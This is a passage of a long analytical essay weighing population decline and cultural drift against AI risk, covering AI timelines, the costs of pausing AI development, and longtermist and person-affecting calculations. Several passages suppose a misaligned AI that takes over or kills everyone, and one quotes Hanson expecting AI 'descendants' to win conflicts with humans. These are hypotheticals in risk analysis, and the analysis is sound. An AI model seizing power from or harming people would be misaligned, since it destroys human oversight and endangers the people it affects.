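3. Three hundred years ago, the world met these conditions. It had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that changed reluctantly. War, famine and disease put them under constant pressure, and neighbours soon replaced any that went wrong.
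4. It no longer meets them. Nation states absorbed the peasant cultures, and the world's elites now share a single culture. Peace, health and wealth mean that cultures hardly ever die. Meanwhile the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and activists change customs for reasons that mostly have nothing to do with survival.
5. Shared norms therefore drift, and some become harmful. Low fertility is the most plausible case. Hanson also suspects drift in rising mental illness and drug addiction, excessive regulation, and overspending on education and medicine.

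He exempts technology and business, where people still try many things and drop the failures. A company can change its software without asking anyone, but a couple who want to marry at twenty and have five children will struggle if employers, landlords and friends all expect something else.

After the innovation pause that Hanson predicts, the insular groups that take over would build a rich, peaceful world culture of their own, which would then start to drift too. At a conference in 2024, he called the decline of our civilisation "pretty bad" but "not existential", according to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*. It would count as existential only if the cycle never ended and kept humanity far below its potential.

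### Adaptive, harmful or just different?

Cultural drift is very hard to measure. For Hanson, a culture is maladaptive if the people who follow it eventually die out, which may take centuries to observe. Until then, almost any unwelcome trend can be called drift. Births can be counted, but drift is not the only possible explanation for their decline. If Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are right that modern life makes a third child expensive, births would fall even in a world full of competing cultures. The Amish can't show which explanation is right, because they have kept out both the global culture and much of modern life.

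*Considerations on Cultural Drift* accepts that today's global culture is badly adapted but calls the predicted collapse of innovation the weakest part of the argument. It quotes Boyd, a scholar of cultural evolution, who thinks scientific institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Boyd would worry more if the world were down to 100,000 people. Hanson thinks Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics.

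A culture can also be adaptive without being good. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out that if the Amish replace liberal Western societies, selection is working as it should, and only people who prefer liberal societies have lost anything. Hanson answered that people value their own culture, and that Romans who liked theirs should have wanted to prevent its fall. He also argues that a lineage must survive for people to achieve anything else through it.

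These replies show that other goals depend on survival, but not that every adaptive custom is worth having. Hanson himself suggests that drift is returning us to the habits of our foraging ancestors, with more leisure, travel and democracy, and less war, domination, religion and childbearing. Most people would be glad to keep several of those changes. We need to judge each norm by its effects, which the theory of drift doesn't do.

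Critics can also argue that people can notice a harmful norm and correct it. Many countries turned against smoking within a few decades, without waiting for rival societies of non-smokers to outbreed them. Hanson thinks cultural drift in general will be much harder to correct. He considers remedies that include splitting the world into small, insular societies and reviving poverty, war and disease, and he admits that these would do severe harm. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* looks for gentler remedies and finds none that would work. For example, the children of unusual communities tend to join the mainstream, and government attempts to redesign national cultures have often ended terribly.

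Societies are most likely to correct a norm when it harms the people who follow it, as smoking does. They are less likely to correct low fertility, because a couple with one child may be happy while the shrinking population harms others, mostly later. People have noticed low birth rates, but no country with a long record of low fertility has yet raised its rate to replacement and kept it there.

### Three slow risks compared

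| | Climate change | Cultural drift | Population decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Already causing harm; about 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies | Under way for over a century, if Hanson is right | World peak between the 2050s and 2080s; very deep decline only after 2200 |
| Warning | Yearly measurements and worsening weather, though some changes could be abrupt | No agreed measure | Births reveal the size of the next generation decades ahead |
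| Reversibility | Removing carbon could lower temperatures, but some lost ice would not return | Norms can change, but a vanished culture is hard to revive | Fertility could rise within a generation, but numbers would take much longer to recover |
| Agreement about the cause | Very strong | Little; the theory is mostly Hanson's | Strong on the arithmetic, weak on why people want fewer children |

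Climate change, cultural drift and population decline are each unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe alone. If one of them did lead to a catastrophe, it would be by leaving humanity weaker when something else went wrong. All three result from ordinary choices whose harms fall largely on other people, and delay makes the damage harder to undo. For example, carbon dioxide builds up in the air, and each small generation has fewer potential parents.

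Climate change comes closest to AI by Ord's criteria for urgency. It is already doing harm, and parts of it could be sudden. Kemp and his co-authors cite a model in which about 2°C of warming triggers the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and the present ice sheet doesn't return even if temperatures come back down. Cultural drift has the weakest evidence, since nobody can yet show that it is happening. If Hanson is right, low fertility is part of the damage that drift does, so adding the risks of drift and population decline together would count that damage twice.

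Population decline is unusual among these risks because demographers can measure it about as well as scientists measure warming, yet nobody has a dependable remedy. It may also be the most self-limiting, since any group that keeps having large families will make up a growing share of the population, while nothing so simple removes carbon from the air. Cheap solar power cuts emissions without requiring people to want less electricity, but no invention so far has raised the birth rate among couples who want only one child.

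## Whether advanced AI will arrive before population decline matters

Advanced AI could make it matter much less how many children people have. Many people who give population decline little thought seem to reason roughly like this:

1. Population decline will do serious harm only after about 2100.
2. Transformative AI will very probably arrive before then.
3. Once it arrives, it will either destroy humanity or remove the harm.
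4. Population decline therefore deserves little weight now.

Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that his real argument against worrying about underpopulation is that "2100 is not a real year". He expects that, unless something kills us first, technology will have changed the world so much by then that speculating about its population is pointless. He thinks AI will probably cause this change, and that genetic engineering for intelligence will if AI doesn't. He puts the chance that neither does at 5–10%, and compares worrying about underpopulation in 2100 to worrying about underpopulation on Mars.

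The economist Scott Sumner makes a more cautious claim in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*. He thinks rapid AI progress could create an "event horizon", a point beyond which nobody can forecast any social trend, including birth rates. That is a reason to distrust both population projections for 2200 and any prediction that population decline will be harmless by then. Giving the problem almost no weight requires Alexander's stronger claim that AI will settle it one way or the other.

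### Harm before 2100

The first premise is false as it stands, because populations age before they shrink, and ageing will do harm well before 2100. Small differences in fertility matter a lot to the size of that harm. Geruso and Spears think that whether women have an average of 1.4 or 1.7 children hardly matters to the total number of future births, but they call the same difference "massive" for welfare systems.

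Alexander accepts that an ageing population will either burden the young or reduce support for the old, and expects this to mean later retirement. But he thinks it odd to worry about both labour shortages and machines taking everyone's jobs, since "You really have to choose one or the other."

A country could face labor shortages from population decline first and job losses from advanced AI later. It might have too few nurses in 2035 and a general shortage of jobs in 2055. It could also have both problems at once, if AI replaced accountants before robots could lift patients out of bed.

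How long the shortage lasts depends on how fast AI spreads. In *My AI Opinions*, a later post, Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He also gives a 50% chance that it will then take more than ten years for AI to actually do half of them. In the scenario he considers most likely, AI takes over more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s, so ageing would cause problems for only a decade or so. If that happened in the 2060s instead, people now in their thirties would already have retired.

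A finance ministry has to plan for both cases, one in which advanced AI arrives before population decline matters and one in which it doesn't. Sumner says governments shouldn't budget in the expectation of fabulous riches from AI, which he compares to winning the lottery. His advice applies to pensions as much as to public debt.

Later retirement, however, is not an existential catastrophe. Population decline might contribute to one through long stagnation and greater vulnerability to other disasters, which would become serious in the 23rd and 24th centuries. The premise that advanced AI will arrive first holds for those harms, although births before 2100 largely determine how many potential parents there will be afterwards.

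### Which comes first

The 2026 expert panel put the chance of AGI before 2100 at about 80%, but Geruso and Spears warned in 2023 against relying on any such technology. They grant that artificial wombs and "synthetic nannies" might one day do the work of raising children, or that minds without human bodies might live the lives that matter. But they ask whether anyone should be confident that this will happen within 300 years, before the number of scientists and engineers has fallen too far. They accept that technology may be leading us towards superabundance, but say depopulation could come first.

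In the main projection behind the depopulation argument, births don't fall below 20 million a year until 2345, so depopulation would come first only if advanced AI arrived a century or more later than forecasters expect. The argument is more persuasive in treating the two as a race. A shrinking population would slow AI research along with everything else, so the chance that AI arrives in time depends partly on birth rates.

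Robin Hanson tried to measure this effect in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*. He assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, which grows until the population peaks and then shrinks. The question is how much innovation remains:

1. Set output at the peak to 1 a year. If the economy then halves every *H* years for ever, all its future output adds up to *H* ÷ ln 2.
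2. An economy that instead kept doubling every *D* years would produce (*D* ÷ ln 2) × (2^(*T*/*D*) − 1) in its first *T* years.
3. The two amounts are equal when *T* = *D* × log₂(1 + *H* ÷ *D*).

So the entire decline produces as much innovation as *T* more years of ordinary growth. Hanson sets *D* at 23.9 years, the world's doubling time since 1980, and assumes that the peak is thirty years away and that the economy then shrinks as fast as the population.

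| Children per woman | Years for the population to halve | Years' worth of innovation after the peak | Total, including thirty years before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 | 28 | 58 |
| 1.48 | 60 | 43 | 73 |
| 1.68 | 120 | 62 | 92 |

In the middle case, total innovation would never exceed what steady growth would have produced by about 2097. Hanson thinks even that estimate is slightly too high, because a real economy would slow down before it peaked.

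His warning applies only if people fail to build cheap human-level AI before the decline goes too far. If they succeed, machines will replace the missing workers, and growth and innovation can continue. But he thought building it in time would be "quite a challenge", and in another post on Overcoming Bias he mentioned human-level AI before the pause only as an "off chance".

His own numbers seem to support a less pessimistic conclusion. If the panel's experts are right, there is roughly an 80% chance that the progress expected by 2097 would be enough for AGI, and even in the lowest row of the table, the world reaches the equivalent of 2082. It also seems wrong to tie AI progress so closely to the size of the economy, because a small industry can grow very quickly in a slow-growing economy if investors are keen enough. METR found that the length of tasks AI models can complete has recently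 doubled every few months. The world economy takes more than twenty years to double.

One reader of the post objected that a slow century with few people isn't much of a loss, because what counts is innovation per year of human life, not per calendar year. This would be right if nothing could go wrong in the meantime. But a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic can happen in any calendar year, and a smaller population would need more of those years to make the same progress.

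It isn't clear whether Hanson still expects the pause to come before AI. In September 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thought it was too early to put much effort into AI risk. In the more recent *This Time Is Always Different*, he argues against pausing AI, but not on the grounds that it is too early. He calls AI systems our "descendants" and says we should expect them to disagree with us and win conflicts with us, as descendants do. A reader commented that Hanson used to think such systems were decades if not centuries away, and asked what had changed his mind. Someone who seems to be Hanson replied only, "I said nothing about timescales here."

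### Would AI remove the harm?

AI might arrive, leave humanity in charge of its future, and have no effect on birth rates or even lower them. The third premise omits this outcome because it allows only for AI to ruin humanity or rescue it.

Sumner imagines a world without superintelligence in which billions of robots as intelligent as people do almost all the work, and everyone lives like a billionaire. He says he has "absolutely no idea" what would happen to fertility there. People might have so many amusements that they would want even fewer children. Or children might become cheap and easy to raise, and large families might give meaning to people who no longer worked.

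Recent research doesn't settle the matter. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents an economic model in which AI's effect on birth rates depends on whether it complements human labour or replaces it. If AI makes workers more productive, wages rise and families can afford more children. If AI is a close substitute for workers, wages could fall, and the effect on births would weaken or reverse. The model also suggests that governments would raise birth rates more by reducing the time it takes to raise children than by speeding up or slowing down automation. In the LessWrong discussion of *A Medium Scenario*, one commenter makes the speculative but reasonable prediction that AI companions and addictive video will make birth rates "crater" because people will no longer form relationships.

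Artificial wombs would probably raise birth rates less than their advocates hope. They would spare women pregnancy, but couples who stop at one child are usually also thinking about the eighteen years it would take to raise another. A machine that could be trusted to look after a toddler would help more.

AI could remove most of the harm from population decline without raising birth rates. If AI systems can do research and maintain power grids, a world of one billion people needn't stagnate, and living standards could rise past the ceiling in Jones's Empty Planet scenario. The main remaining loss would be that fewer people exist, which matters on the total view but not on a person-affecting view.

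Genetic enhancement, Alexander's other route, is a weaker remedy than AI. More intelligent people would presumably invent more per head, but if they also had 1.5 children per couple, each generation would still be smaller than the last. Enhancement would then raise the ceiling but not remove it. Some of the scenarios that Alexander leaves out of his 5–10% would therefore still have the problem.

AI might also make low birth rates more dangerous, because a shrinking population could make gradual disempowerment more likely. A country without enough workers has a strong reason to hand jobs to machines early, and a country without enough soldiers may do the same in its army. Nobody has shown that this is happening, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that one threat must cancel the other.

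### How much weight is left

Suppose, for now, that population decline matters only if transformative AI never arrives. Let *q* be the probability that it never arrives, and *d* the probability that population decline would then lead to an existential catastrophe. The existential risk from population decline is *q* × *d*. On Alexander's figures, *q* is 5% to 10%, and on the expert panel's it is about 20%. Nobody has a good estimate of *d*, so the table uses three values.

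| *d* | *q* = 5% | *q* = 10% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 10% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |

Ord puts the risk from climate change and nuclear war at one in 1,000 each, and the risk from AI at one in ten. If *d* is 1%, population decline is about as dangerous as climate change on Alexander's higher figure and twice as dangerous on the panel's, although Ord's estimates cover one century and the estimate for population decline covers several. For population decline to be as dangerous as AI, *d* would have to be 50% on the panel's figure and 100% on Alexander's higher one. So anyone who accepts Ord's estimate for AI can hardly rank population decline above it, but could still reasonably rank it alongside nuclear war. Ord's figure for AI needs no similar discount, since it already includes an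 even chance that nobody builds such a system this century.

Someone who thinks AI is much less dangerous might rank the risks differently. The tournament superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%. If *q* is 20%, population decline would match that estimate with a *d* of only 1.9%.

This calculation is too simple in at least three ways. First, it uses the wrong deadline. The worst harm from depopulation comes long after 2100, and advanced AI that hasn't arrived by then may still arrive in 2150. If the chance that it still hasn't arrived halved with each further century, the panel's 20% would fall to 10% by 2200 and 5% by 2300.

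However, worlds without advanced AI by 2100 would also be unusual in other ways. In many of them, research would have slowed early or a war would have wrecked the chip industry. A shrinking population would do more damage there than in a world that was otherwise going well. The right value of *d* is the one for these worlds, which may be several times the average.

The harm could also outlast the arrival of AI. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems too powerful for us to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that humanity's potential will be permanently curtailed in some other way. Taken together, these leave a 56% chance that things go well. Suppose the harm from depopulation persisted in a tenth of the worlds where they do. With *q* at 10%, the weight would rise from 10% to

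10% + (90% × 56% × 10%) = 15%

A modest doubt about whether AI would solve the problem therefore matters about as much as Alexander's doubt about whether AI will come.

Alexander says he doesn't spend many "brain cycles" on this "weird sliver of probability space". That's sensible for one blogger with other things to write about, but it would be a poor rule for a whole civilisation. Homeowners insure against fires that are much less likely than 5%, and a civilisation could spare a few hundred people to think about a risk of that size.

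### What it costs to delay AI

Delaying AI could be dangerous if the world will need it to cope with a shrinking population. Hanson makes this argument against people who want to slow AI down, because he thinks it will already be hard to develop advanced AI before population decline matters.

His equation can show how much would be lost through a delay. One example uses the middle case, with 73 years' worth of innovation left, and assumes that a pause stops everything that might contribute to AI while the rest of the economy carries on. This assumption is extreme because better chips and cheaper electricity would still help when AI research resumed.

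| Length of a pause that starts now | Years' worth of innovation lost | Years' worth left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 | 63 |
| 50 years | 44 | 29 |
| 100 years | 60 | 13 |

A ten-year pause would use up about a seventh of what is left and would end before the world's population started to fall, even in the UN's low projection. A pause of a century would use up more than four-fifths, and humanity might then lack the means to build AI for a very long time. Because depopulation takes generations, it is a serious objection only to pauses that last for generations.

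Another way to approach the question is to ask how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits of AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a case in which AI immediately makes everyone infinitely rich but first carries a one-off chance of killing everyone. If AI doesn't also lengthen lives, the highest acceptable risk is

1 ÷ (1 + (*γ* − 1) × *v*) × 1 ÷ (1 + (*γ* − 1) × *g* ÷ *r*)

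Here *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. A year of life is worth *v* times a year's consumption, and Jones sets *v* at 6 for Americans today. Without AI, consumption would grow at rate *g*. The future is discounted at rate *r*, which is higher if the population is shrinking, because fewer people will be alive to enjoy that future.

When *γ* = 2 and *g* and *r* are both 2%, the acceptable risk is 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1%. The acceptable risk is this low even for infinite wealth because, when *γ* is above one, there is a limit to how good any amount of money can make a life. When *γ* is just above one, that limit is extremely high, and the acceptable risk is 93%.

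Jones doesn't apply this formula to depopulation, but it is easy to do:

| | Acceptable risk if *γ* = 2 | Acceptable risk if *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's figures | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Birth rate one percentage point lower (*r* = 3%) | 8.6% | 3.3% |
| No growth at all without AI (*g* = 0) | 14.3% | 7.7% |

Fewer births alone hardly change how much AI risk is worth taking. Stagnation matters more. If growth without AI stopped tomorrow, it would be worth taking two or three times as much risk. But growth would fade over many decades, so the effect today must be much smaller.

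Medicine has a larger effect than either. If AI also cut death rates in half, the acceptable risk with *γ* = 2 would be 30%. Jones adds that it may be best to wait for as long as waiting makes AI safer. *The AI Dilemma*, which summarizes and extends his paper for effective altruists, looked for the best length of pause, and a correction in August 2025 found that pausing is best in some cases.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a medical case for developing superintelligence quickly. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure ageing. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If the only choice were between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching would increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of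 it killing everyone was below about 97% (1 − 40 ÷ 1,400).

The startling figure comes from a comparison with never building advanced AI, which is a poor alternative to compare with. If people can instead wait while safety research reduces the risk, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years, or longer if the initial risk is very high and falls slowly. He often favours moving quickly until a system is ready, then pausing for some months or years before using it widely, because researchers learn most from testing the actual system. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If doctors found another way to slow ageing, fewer people would die during the wait, and the best delay could be decades.

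Falling birth rates play no part in this case for haste, because Bostrom takes a person-affecting view throughout, and on that view nobody loses anything by not being born. On an impersonal view, which also counts people who may never exist, depopulation is a loss, but so is every generation that an AI catastrophe would prevent. Bostrom notes that even very long delays can then be worthwhile if they make such a catastrophe less likely. Someone arguing for haste can't simply add the loss of the unborn to the deaths of the living, because those deaths get so much weight only on a view that doesn't count the unborn.

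Bostrom doesn't claim that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds the best date for superintelligence all things considered. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he said the person-affecting view is not the one he would endorse overall. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

A pause could also halt AI development before superintelligence but still allow AI that replaces workers. Rodriguez and Cox describe a scenario called Plan A, in which countries stop development in the mid-2030s, once AI systems outperform top human experts. The number of these AI workers doubles once or twice a year, governments have to cap economic growth at one doubling a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. The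 growth figures are very optimistic, and systems that capable might already be dangerous. But if anything like this is possible, a world with few children could have all the researchers it needed without building superintelligence.

Population decline counts most heavily against an indefinite ban. Bostrom lists a short moratorium becoming permanent among the ways a pause could go wrong. He also reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, though they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. If they are right about the danger, a few centuries of stagnation would be a small harm by comparison. Someone who puts the danger at 1% should be much more reluctant to accept that stagnation, and should want any treaty to specify the conditions for resuming research.

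## How much is lost if each threat comes true

Expected deaths are the number of people who would die multiplied by the probability of the event. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance that AI kills everyone means 82 million expected deaths. The tournament superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, and the AI experts put it at 3%. At today's population, those estimates mean about 31 million and 250 million expected deaths, respectively. People can find these numbers alarming without caring about the distant future.

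Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They combine Ord's figures for AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and full-scale nuclear war (5%) into a 17% chance that one of these kills at least five billion people within a century. If the risk is the same in every decade, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

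Shulman and Thornley then consider a set of precautions that would cost the United States less than $400 billion. If these lowered the risk over the decade by only 0.1 percentage points, they would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Using the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation puts on a life, $7 million, and a steep discount for the delay, Shulman and Thornley value the benefit at $646 billion. About four-fifths of that would go to Americans already alive.

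Shulman and Thornley's figure for AI is probably too high as an estimate of deaths. Ord's 10% includes catastrophes that people survive without any power over their future, and Shulman and Thornley count all of it as deaths. If only half of that risk were lethal, the 17% would fall to about 12%. The 0.1-point reduction is their own judgment, which they don't defend in detail. But the basic argument requires only a modest chance that AI kills billions of people.

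Expected deaths don't provide a similar argument about depopulation, because nobody dies when a couple decides not to have a second child. An ageing country may have too few nurses, and some old people may die sooner as a result, but even a 0.01% chance of AI killing everyone means 820,000 expected deaths. Anyone who thinks depopulation is a comparable loss must be counting something besides deaths, usually the people who will never be born.

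### People who are never born

In one hypothetical world, a misaligned AI kills everyone in 2040. In another, AI does no harm, but women have an average of one child each, and humanity dwindles peacefully for about 800 years until the last person dies of old age. If ten billion people at a time could otherwise have lived on Earth for a million years, with lifespans of 100 years, there would have been 100 trillion lives.

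| | Everyone dies in 2040 | Humanity dwindles over 800 years |
|---|---|---|
| People killed | About nine billion | None |
| Births still to come | About two billion | About 20 billion |
| Loss on a person-affecting view | Around 40 years of life for each person killed | Hardship for people living in an emptying world |
| Share of the 100 trillion lives lost, on the total view | 99.998% | 99.98% |

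On the total view, the two worlds are almost equally bad, because the second contains only about 18 billion more lives, a tiny fraction of 100 trillion. On a person-affecting view, the first is horrific, while the second may be only sad. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, a post on the EA Forum, grants that creating happy people may have no value, but says that the premature deaths of everyone alive would still be a vast harm, so even fairly small reductions in the risk could be well worth their cost.

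A strict person-affecting view may not even count much of the hardship in the second world. If birth rates had been higher, couples would have had different children at different times, so a lonely pensioner in 2700 would probably never have existed. As long as her life is worth living, low birth rates haven't made her worse off. The only people they clearly harm are those who would have existed anyway, such as people alive today who will grow old with too few younger workers to support them.

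Person-affecting views don't always favour caution about AI, however, as Bostrom's medical case for haste shows.

In *Debate*, a review of *After the Spike*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks disagreements about depopulation may come down to whether an extra person does more good or harm to everyone else, and whether human lives have value in themselves. The second question explains why people who accept the same projections can disagree about how bad depopulation would be. Chappell also calls low fertility perhaps the most probable extinction risk, but this overlooks how easily one growing group could prevent extinction.

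Many people's intuitions fall somewhere between the two views. They think a couple who stop at one child have wronged nobody, but they would be sorry if population decline ended humanity in the 29th century. Suppose such a person gives a life that never begins a thousandth of the weight of a life cut short. The 100 trillion missing lives would still count for as much as 100 billion deaths, over ten times the number of people killed in 2040. Anyone who gives unborn people even a little weight therefore needs to know how many of them there could be.

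### Five million figures or three

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill represents future people with stick figures, each standing for ten billion lives. If ten billion people at a time live on Earth for another 500 million years, and each lives for a century, future people would need five million figures, enough to fill 20,000 pages. Everyone born so far would need about twelve figures.

In a more cautious calculation in 2013, Bostrom assumed a population of only one billion, lasting for a billion years, which gives ten quadrillion lives (10¹⁶). Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites these estimates alongside much larger ones by Greaves and MacAskill, who allow for 10²⁷ lives if people settle the solar system and 10³⁶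 if they settle the Milky Way.

All these estimates are of how many people could live, not how many demographers think are likely to. Geruso and Spears's main projection has fewer than 30 billion births still to come. That would reduce MacAskill's five million figures, each representing 10 billion people, to three. The future would then contain less than a millionth as many people, and the value of saving it from AI would fall by the same factor. Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk would save about 300 future lives instead of 100 million.

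In this case, future people would outnumber present people by less than four to one. A 1% chance of extinction from AI would mean 82 million expected deaths and the expected loss of about 300 million future lives. That is still terrible and worth preventing, but it no longer automatically outweighs every other cause.

The demographic argument also makes depopulation more important on the total view. Thorstad points out that if at most 20 to 30 billion people will live in the future, though vastly more could, raising that number may matter far more than protecting the future from catastrophe.

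One reply is that even a small chance of a vast future dominates the calculation. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that the population recovers and fills all five million of MacAskill's figures, that chance adds 500 figures to the expected total, while the projection of permanently low fertility contributes only three. An AI catastrophe would destroy that chance along with everything else, so preventing one would still have enormous value.

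This restores the importance of AI without making depopulation less important. Let *s* be the chance that humanity survives AI, *h* the chance that its population then recovers, and *V* the number of lives in the vast future. The expected number of lives is roughly

*s* × *h* × *V*

If *s* is 90% and *h* is 10%, adding a percentage point to *h* does nine times as much good as adding one to *s*. If both are 90%, they do equal good. Raftery and Ševčíková's estimate implies a 10% chance that fertility will be back at replacement in 2300, but high-fertility groups would have much longer than that to grow, so *h* should probably be well above 10%.

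It is also doubtful that surviving the next few decades would make a vast future much more likely. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, another EA Forum post, suggests that preventing extinction might mostly lead to futures only slightly better than extinction. For instance, a civilisation that escaped an AI takeover in 2040 might destroy itself in a war in 2060.

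Some philosophers also refuse to base decisions on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Governments have a practical reason to do the same. Shulman and Thornley warn that a policy based on the overwhelming value of future generations could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for minuscule reductions in risk, and that voters would never accept it.

But the chance of a long future may not be tiny. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that a very high or very low probability of humans surviving for a billion years would be overconfident. This is a fair point about survival, but MacAskill's total also requires ten billion people to be alive for nearly all of that time.

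Birth rates might stop mattering if software could have experiences worth valuing. Thorstad notes that a digital population programmed to expand could come much closer to its maximum size than a human one would. On the total view, how AI develops might then determine almost all of the future's value. A world of happy machines without humans might be no loss on that view, although it would still be an existential catastrophe as defined earlier.

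### One dangerous century or many

Humanity would have to survive five million centuries to reach MacAskill's total, and preventing an AI catastrophe would get it through only one of them. Thorstad argues that longtermist calculations often leave out the risks in the other centuries. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need the average risk per century to be below about two in a million. Ord's estimate for this century is about 90,000 times that.

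In a simple model, every century that humanity survives contains *v* lives, and every century has the same risk of extinction, *r*.

1. The expected number of future lives is *v* × ((1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + …), which equals *v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*.
2. If someone eliminated all the risk in the present century, humanity would be certain of this century's *v* lives and would then have the same prospects as before. The total would be *v* + *v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*, which equals *v* ÷ *r*.
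3. The difference between the two totals is *v*.

So making one century perfectly safe is worth exactly one more century of life, or ten billion lives if *v* is ten billion. This is true whether the risk is 1% or 50%, because a higher risk means more danger to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel.

The result changes if later centuries are safer than this one. Removing a ten-point risk from AI now is worth 10% × *v* ÷ (risk in each later century):

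| Risk of extinction in each later century | Expected lives saved by removing a ten-point risk now |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5 billion |
| 1% | 100 billion |
| 0.1% | 1 trillion |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 trillion |

Claiming that humanity will always face grave dangers therefore weakens the case for treating any one of them as astronomically important. *High risk, low reward*, another of Thorstad's papers, defends this conclusion across a range of assumptions. Anyone who thinks present risk is high can keep the astronomical figures only by believing that risk will soon fall by many orders of magnitude and stay low, an idea known as the time of perils.

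Ord thinks something like this could happen. Thorstad doubts it, partly because every future generation would have to cooperate. Each might have to make large sacrifices to keep risk extremely low, even though it would bear only a small part of the harm from extinction, and earlier generations could not punish a later one for being careless.

He shows how much these assumptions matter using Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the benefits of spending $250 billion on biosecurity. In their most favourable model, saving a year of life costs between 12.5 cents and $5. If total existential risk is 20% a century and the money reduces only this century's biological risk, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. If total risk is only 1% a century, the cost is $13 to $50, which is less than the charities' cost.

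How fast a population grows can matter as much as the risk it faces. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, settlers spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and spending on human survival beats spending on global health if the risk of extinction is below 1.34% a century. If each colony needs a thousand years to fill up before it sends people to the next star, as Thorstad supposes, the risk has to be below about 0.145% a century.

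These are good objections to any claim to know that reducing AI risk is worth trillions of lives, but they don't show that it isn't. Even a 1% chance that later risk will fall to one in a million per century adds 10 trillion lives to the expected benefit, far more than the five billion in the first row of the table. Thorstad's deeper worry is that if earlier calculations missed three factors this large, the present ones have probably missed others. That is a reason to put little trust in any astronomical total, whether it concerns AI or birth rates.

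High existential risk in every century also makes depopulation less important. If the risk is one in six per century, humanity has a 58% chance of surviving for 300 years, about when very low populations might start to matter, and a 23% chance of lasting through an 800-year decline.

### When lost people are never replaced

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the second and third is greater than the difference between the first and second, because only extinction prevents all later generations from existing. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, point out that this argument relies on the survivors having enough children for the population to recover. The two economists examined that assumption in three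 models:

- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land and other resources each, so they can afford more children, and the population returns to its old size.
- In the social determinants model, people have as many children as their culture considers normal. A disaster that kills half of humanity doesn't change this, so the population stays half as large for ever.
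- In the Barro-Becker model, parents weigh the benefits of children against their costs. After a disaster, workers are scarce and wages rise. People can afford more children, but taking time off work to raise them also costs more. With standard values, the second effect wins if the disaster kills more than about 13% of people, and the population eventually falls by an even larger percentage.

Of the three population models, only the Malthusian one guarantees recovery, and it fits modern societies badly because people have had fewer children as they have grown richer. In the other two, a disaster that kills half of humanity could do at least half as much long-term damage as extinction.

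Alexandrie and Eden then ask where a donor's money would do the most good. For each disaster, they take the percentage of all present and future lives that would be lost and divide it by the percentage of present lives that would be lost. Extinction scores 1. A disaster that kills half of humanity also scores 1 if the population never recovers, but close to zero if it recovers quickly.

This score measures cost-effectiveness only if governments have already divided their spending so that an extra dollar protects the same number of present lives whichever disaster it helps to prevent. In that case, a donor who also cares about future lives should help prevent the disasters with the highest scores, and extinction gets no special priority.

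They also find that if a nuclear war destroys half the world's capital along with half its people, the population stays at half its earlier size. Each survivor has as much equipment to work with as before, so wages don't change, and neither does the number of children people want.

In one example, Alexandrie and Eden combine bed nets with investment. Saving a life with bed nets costs about $5,000, and giving that person an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. If the person's descendants permanently enlarge the population, and the future contains 10²⁴ lives, then $100 saves 275 billion future lives in expectation. That is about a thousand times more than Greaves and MacAskill estimated for biosecurity. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the number literally.

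The result depends on some strong assumptions:

- Every good life adds the same value whenever it is lived, and most lives will be in the far future.
- Governments care mainly about people alive now, spend something on every risk and divide the money efficiently.
- A world with half the people and half the capital is just as productive per person.
- The same model of family size holds indefinitely.

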